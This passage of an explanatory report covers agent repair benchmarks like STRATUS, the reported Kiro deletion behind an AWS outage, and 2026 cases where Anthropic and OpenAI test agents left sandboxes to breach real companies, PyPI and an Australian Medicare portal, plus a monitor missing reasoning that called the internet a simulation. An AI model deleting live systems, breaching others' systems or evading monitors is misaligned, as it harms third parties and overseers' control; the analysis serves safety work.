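The researchers ran STRATUS with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark that creates failures in emulated cloud systems. They also ran two reduced versions of STRATUS.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 s | $0.16 |
| Retries that start from the state the last attempt left | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 s | $0.93 |
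| Retries after undoing the last attempt | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 s | $0.88 |

Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt and took the longest, because a failed repair usually left the system harder to fix. The full version retried at least once on more than 80% of problems and at least five times on more than 30%.

STRATUS did not need a good diagnosis to do this. On 26 other problems in the same benchmark, where the only task was to find the cause of a failure, it was right 34.6% of the time. Undo let it keep trying repairs until one passed its checks. Knight's staff had no such check, so they could not quickly learn that removing the code had been a mistake.

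The comparison with other agents is less conclusive. The best other agent solved six of the 13 problems in about a quarter of the time STRATUS took. STRATUS solved three more, a gap that chance could easily produce with so few problems. On ITBench, another benchmark, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 repair problems (50%), against 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. But in eight ITBench problems it relied on the fact that restarting a failing component removed the fault, which is a quirk of the test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work in practice, since a wrong setting is still wrong after a restart. With two weaker models, STRATUS solved only 3 of the 13 AIOpsLab problems.

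The proof covers the system only before and after each transaction, so it leaves out the effect on customers in between. When the agent stops a service to replace it, customers lose the service, and undoing the repair does not reverse that outage. The 20-command limit does not limit how long the commands take. The researchers also say that exact undo is hard for an application's own data and for its dealings with the outside world. The shop's 40 orders in cents are an example of the first, and Knight's trades are an example of the second.

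Kang and colleagues object that people can inspect STRATUS's undo stack only after the agent has acted, because the stack grows as the agent works. STRATUS does try to make sure beforehand that each command has an undo, but not that the whole sequence of undos will restore the system.

A rule like this might not have saved Knight. STRATUS counts a system as fixed when the alerts have cleared, user requests succeed and the components are running. Knight's risk monitor produced no automatic alerts, its servers were running, and the market accepted its orders. The score would have needed to include something like the value of shares that no customer had ordered. With such a score, an undo agent would have put the new code back on the seven servers, but the trades already made would have stood.

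There is less evidence from live operation. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud software, classes the STRATUS result as benchmark evidence and also covers agents that operators already use on real incidents. One of them, XiHe, helped with over 3,000 incidents in 12 months and cut the time to find a cause by 25.8%. Another, DualLane, had a 7.1% rate of agent-caused errors after more than a year of use. Every report of live use comes from the company that built the agent, and nobody has replicated the results independently. Researchers are also starting to measure recovery separately. *UndoBench* (2026) pairs 36 business workflows with 36 faults to test whether an agent that can do a task can also recover when an outside system fails partway through.

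### Kiro and the AWS outage of December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that an AI agent had caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change the system in mid-December, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS normally requires a second person's approval, but the engineers did not need it, and the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them. A senior employee called this and another outage "small but entirely foreseeable", a remark also reported in Financial Express' *Amazon's AI tool took independent actions, triggered multiple AWS outages, says report*.

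Amazon published what GeekWire called an unusually pointed rebuttal. The two accounts differ mainly on the cause and the scale.

| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | An agent acting without intervention | User error, in the form of a role with the wrong permissions |
| Extent | 13 hours, in a system that customers use | "Extremely limited", one service in one of 39 regions |
| Other incidents | At least one more, involving another Amazon AI tool | No second event affected AWS |

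The service was AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending. A spokesperson quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon’s cloud unit hit by outage involving AI tools in December* said the disruption was brief and occurred in one of the two regions in mainland China. In its post, Amazon did not give a duration or dispute that Kiro had deleted the environment. It argued that any developer tool or person with those permissions could have done the same.

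Both explanations can be true, because the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent chose it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It is unclear from either account whether somebody approved the deletion or had turned off the authorization request. Amazon then made review by a second person mandatory for access to live systems, a check that Knight's router deployment had also lacked.

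Deleting and recreating an environment is a routine way to undo changes in a disposable container. In a live system, the deletion takes effect at once, but rebuilding can take hours, and customers have no service until it is finished. The service did come back in this case, so it was closer to a slow recovery than an irreversible loss, though neither side says whether any data disappeared.

The outage also did little harm. Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption. Customers can usually wait a day to look at their cloud bill, and the other 38 regions were separate enough to be unaffected. If the reported 13 hours are right, the outage lasted 17 times as long as the Knight router's malfunction. How tightly a deployment is coupled depends less on how fast someone can reverse it than on what outsiders do with the system's output in the meantime.

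According to Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Amazon published another correction three weeks later, on 11 March, this time about outages in its online shop. Amazon said that AI-written code had caused none of them and that only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A person took the action, so a rule limiting what agents may do would not have stopped it. A second reviewer would have helped only if they knew the wiki was out of date.

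## Test sandboxes that were connected to real systems

The word "sandbox" implies two properties. A sandbox can be reset, meaning its owner can return it to its starting state or delete it. It is also isolated, meaning nothing the agent does inside it affects a real system. A sandbox can be resettable without being isolated, though people easily assume the two go together because a coding agent's disposable container usually has both. A reset restores only what is inside the sandbox. If an agent in a container changes a record in another company's database, deleting the container leaves the record changed and may also destroy the log of how it happened.

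Missing isolation is also harder to notice than a failed reset. Files left over from one test tend to disrupt the next, whereas an open internet connection makes no difference until an agent uses it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both found out weeks or months late that agents in their tests had entered other organizations' systems.

### What has to be isolated

| Part | What isolation requires | What a reset cannot undo if isolation fails |
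|---|---|---|
| Files | The agent works only on copies | Changes to folders shared with a real computer |
| Processes | The agent cannot see or control programs outside | The effects of stopping or starting those programs |
| Network | Only approved connections are open | Anything the agent sent to, changed on or read from another machine |
| Credentials | No password or key inside works on a real system | Whatever the agent or anyone else did with the key |
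| Shared services | The agent has its own database, software registry and so on | Entries that other people have already read or installed |

A real password in the sandbox does little harm while the network is closed, and keeping passwords from the agent reduces the harm an open network can do. In Anthropic's tests, the open network was enough to cause harm because the agents found working credentials outside the sandbox.

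### Anthropic's test runs and what they damaged

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs in which Claude models entered the systems of three real organizations.

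The tests measured hacking skill by having each model try to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that built the tests. In four runs, the model attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one.

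In another run, a reset feature helped cause the breach. The test environment shut down the target machine after 24 hours, as configured. The model searched for the missing machine and ended up in other companies' systems.

In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident and more detail on the consequences. The assessment does not list the repairs, so the third column gives the repairs such damage normally requires.

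| Model | What it did to others | What the owner has to repair | What nobody can restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data, changed records and deleted a user's account | Put back the records and the account, and replace any exposed passwords | The secrecy of the users' data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, and entered one company's live database | Replace the stolen credentials and check everything they gave access to | The secrecy of what the model read |
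| An internal research model | Downloaded files and installed a remote-control script | Find and remove the script, and look for other changes | The secrecy of the files |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's system | Not described in detail | Not described in detail |

The Opus 4.7 incident shows that one run can require several kinds of recovery. The company could restore a deleted account from a backup and change a stolen password. But the model had also downloaded users' e-mail addresses and chat histories. The model counted 433 users, and the company may have to notify all of them. Anthropic can delete its copies, but the company has to trust Anthropic that they are gone. The model stopped when the company's system no longer responded, so there may also have been an outage.

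Mythos 5 put its package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install software. PyPI's security systems removed the package within about an hour. By then it had run on the 15 systems, and PyPI could delete only its own copy.

Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in sandboxes to look for malware. One of these sandboxes contained credentials for the company's live database, and the model used them. The company could throw away the sandbox, but it had not isolated the credentials. The test environment had the same gap, since it could be reset but was not sealed.

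### Months before anyone noticed

Of the first three incidents Anthropic found, the earliest happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and identified all three incidents by the next day. The fourth incident happened in January. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the first review missed the batch of records containing it, and Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for outside investigators. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

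Neither Irregular nor the first two organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed the activity. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives two reasons why Irregular missed it. Such cases occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking test are also full of attacks by design, so monitoring software has to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones.

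Anthropic has also said that it generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, which makes six runs in 141,006 easy to miss. A random 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of including at least one of the six, and a 1% sample about a 6% chance. The reviewer would still have had to recognize the problem.

A victim's backups can expire if it is notified months late. Suppose a company kept its database on Railway, where even monthly snapshots expire after three months. If an agent changed the company's records in early April, the last snapshot from before the change would expire in early July, about three weeks before Anthropic sent its notices. Even if the company had an older copy, it would do better to correct only the altered entries than to restore the whole database. It could find those entries from Anthropic's record of the run, provided that Anthropic shares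 it.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organizations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. It also told PyPI. It had not reached one of the organizations by 30 July, but later reported that it had notified every affected party.

Irregular says that the test with the fictional company's name led models from several of its AI company customers to attack the same real domain. The domain's owner would need records from each of those companies to learn everything that happened. Anthropic's records are consistent with this, since Opus 4.7 found accounts in the owner's system that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there.

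### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending during an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website of the country's health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. Dates are in Australian time.

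| Event | Date | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
| The agency's security staff find the e-mail | 11 September | 1 |
| They confirm the weakness in the portal | 15 September | 4 |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency. It emailed an address for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the government was also checking whether the agent had affected three other agencies.

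OpenAI said in its e-mail that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence that the model read patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything.

The agency can delete the test file, but it cannot undo the reading. It can limit what someone could do with the information by fixing the weakness and changing any setting that is dangerous for others to know. Waghmare and Sufi's registry rates read-only tools R0, which suits an agent reading data it is allowed to see. The rating does not suit an agent reading someone else's private files, because the disclosure is permanent even though no data changes.

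An irreversible action isn't necessarily severe. If OpenAI's review is right, the agent learned how a statistics website works but nothing about any patient, whereas Opus 4.7 took chat histories. But the government relied on OpenAI for much of this information because its own systems had not detected the agent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why the systems missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

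### Recovery in somebody else's system

The recoverability test gives different answers on the two sides of the boundary.

| Condition | Anthropic's test environment | The company that Opus 4.7 attacked | The Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time? | Yes | Only if old enough backups survive | No, a disclosure has no undo window |
| Saved state survives? | Yes, the test can start again | Not reported | Not relevant to what the agent read |
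| Agent's owner can restore it? | Yes, with Irregular | No, only the company can | No, only Services Australia can |
| No outsider has acted on it? | Yes | Not reported | No later use reported |

Inside the test environment, one party has the saved state, the authority to restore it and the records. After a breach, the victim has the backups and the right to use them, but the AI company has the only detailed record of what the agent did. Neither can complete the repair alone, and the victim can't begin until somebody tells it about the breach. The 83 days before OpenAI's e-mail were therefore not slack in Perrow's sense, because the people who could have used that time for repairs did not know that repairs were needed.

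The agent cannot repair the damage itself either. Even if it had recorded every change, it would have to enter the system without permission again to reverse them. Anthropic's internal research model limited the harm by stopping when it recognized a real company, but stopping does not remove an installed script or return downloaded files.

A victim may also want the AI company both to keep its records as evidence and to delete them because they contain stolen data. Anthropic has published one run's record and held back the others to protect the affected organizations. Irregular recommends agreeing in advance on how to share such records, which would save time when a breach occurs.

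### What changed afterwards

In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and resumed them with new rules for the organizations that run them:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside.
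- Testers verify this before every evaluation.
- They also confirm that the task can be solved, because agents often look elsewhere when a target is offline.
- The instructions tell the model what it must not touch, instead of only describing the environment.
- A monitor watches the run and ends it if the model leaves the permitted area.

Anthropic's later experiments suggest that written instructions are the weakest of these measures. The researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and added a reminder to use only the systems named in the task. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. A closed connection does not lose its effect over later steps. Permission to give up may help more than reminders. When the researchers let the internal research model end a broken task without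 penalty, it did so in every replay within four steps of losing its target.

New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in Anthropic's tests. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation.

Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers have it, and that a less realistic test may underestimate what a model could do in the wrong hands. Deliberate access can still be risky. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, intentionally gave Mythos 5 internet access in one of its tests, the model took unauthorized actions. For tests that need a connection, Anthropic plans to work out with the testers whether they can reliably detect and stop a run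 that goes too far.

Irregular disabled the affected test and expanded its manual reviews. It also plans to recheck fictional company names before each run, because someone can register a matching domain at any time. OpenAI applied its strictest safeguards to all work involving its Astra models or hacking, and kept many of these workloads paused until it had moved them to more secure environments.

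Anthropic also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR can interview employees and see records from outside the period of the incidents. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is a separate project about the speed of the company's research (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would describe further safety and security measures in the coming weeks (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

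Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose incidents like these. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two. That regulator then has to pass the warning on to the owner of the affected system.

Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review by government agencies. By December the government was planning AI safety legislation for 2027, and according to Information Age, the breach strengthened the case for it. If a law had required AI companies to tell victims within 15 days of discovering a breach, OpenAI would have had to write to Services Australia by 27 August, two weeks before it did. The law would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach.
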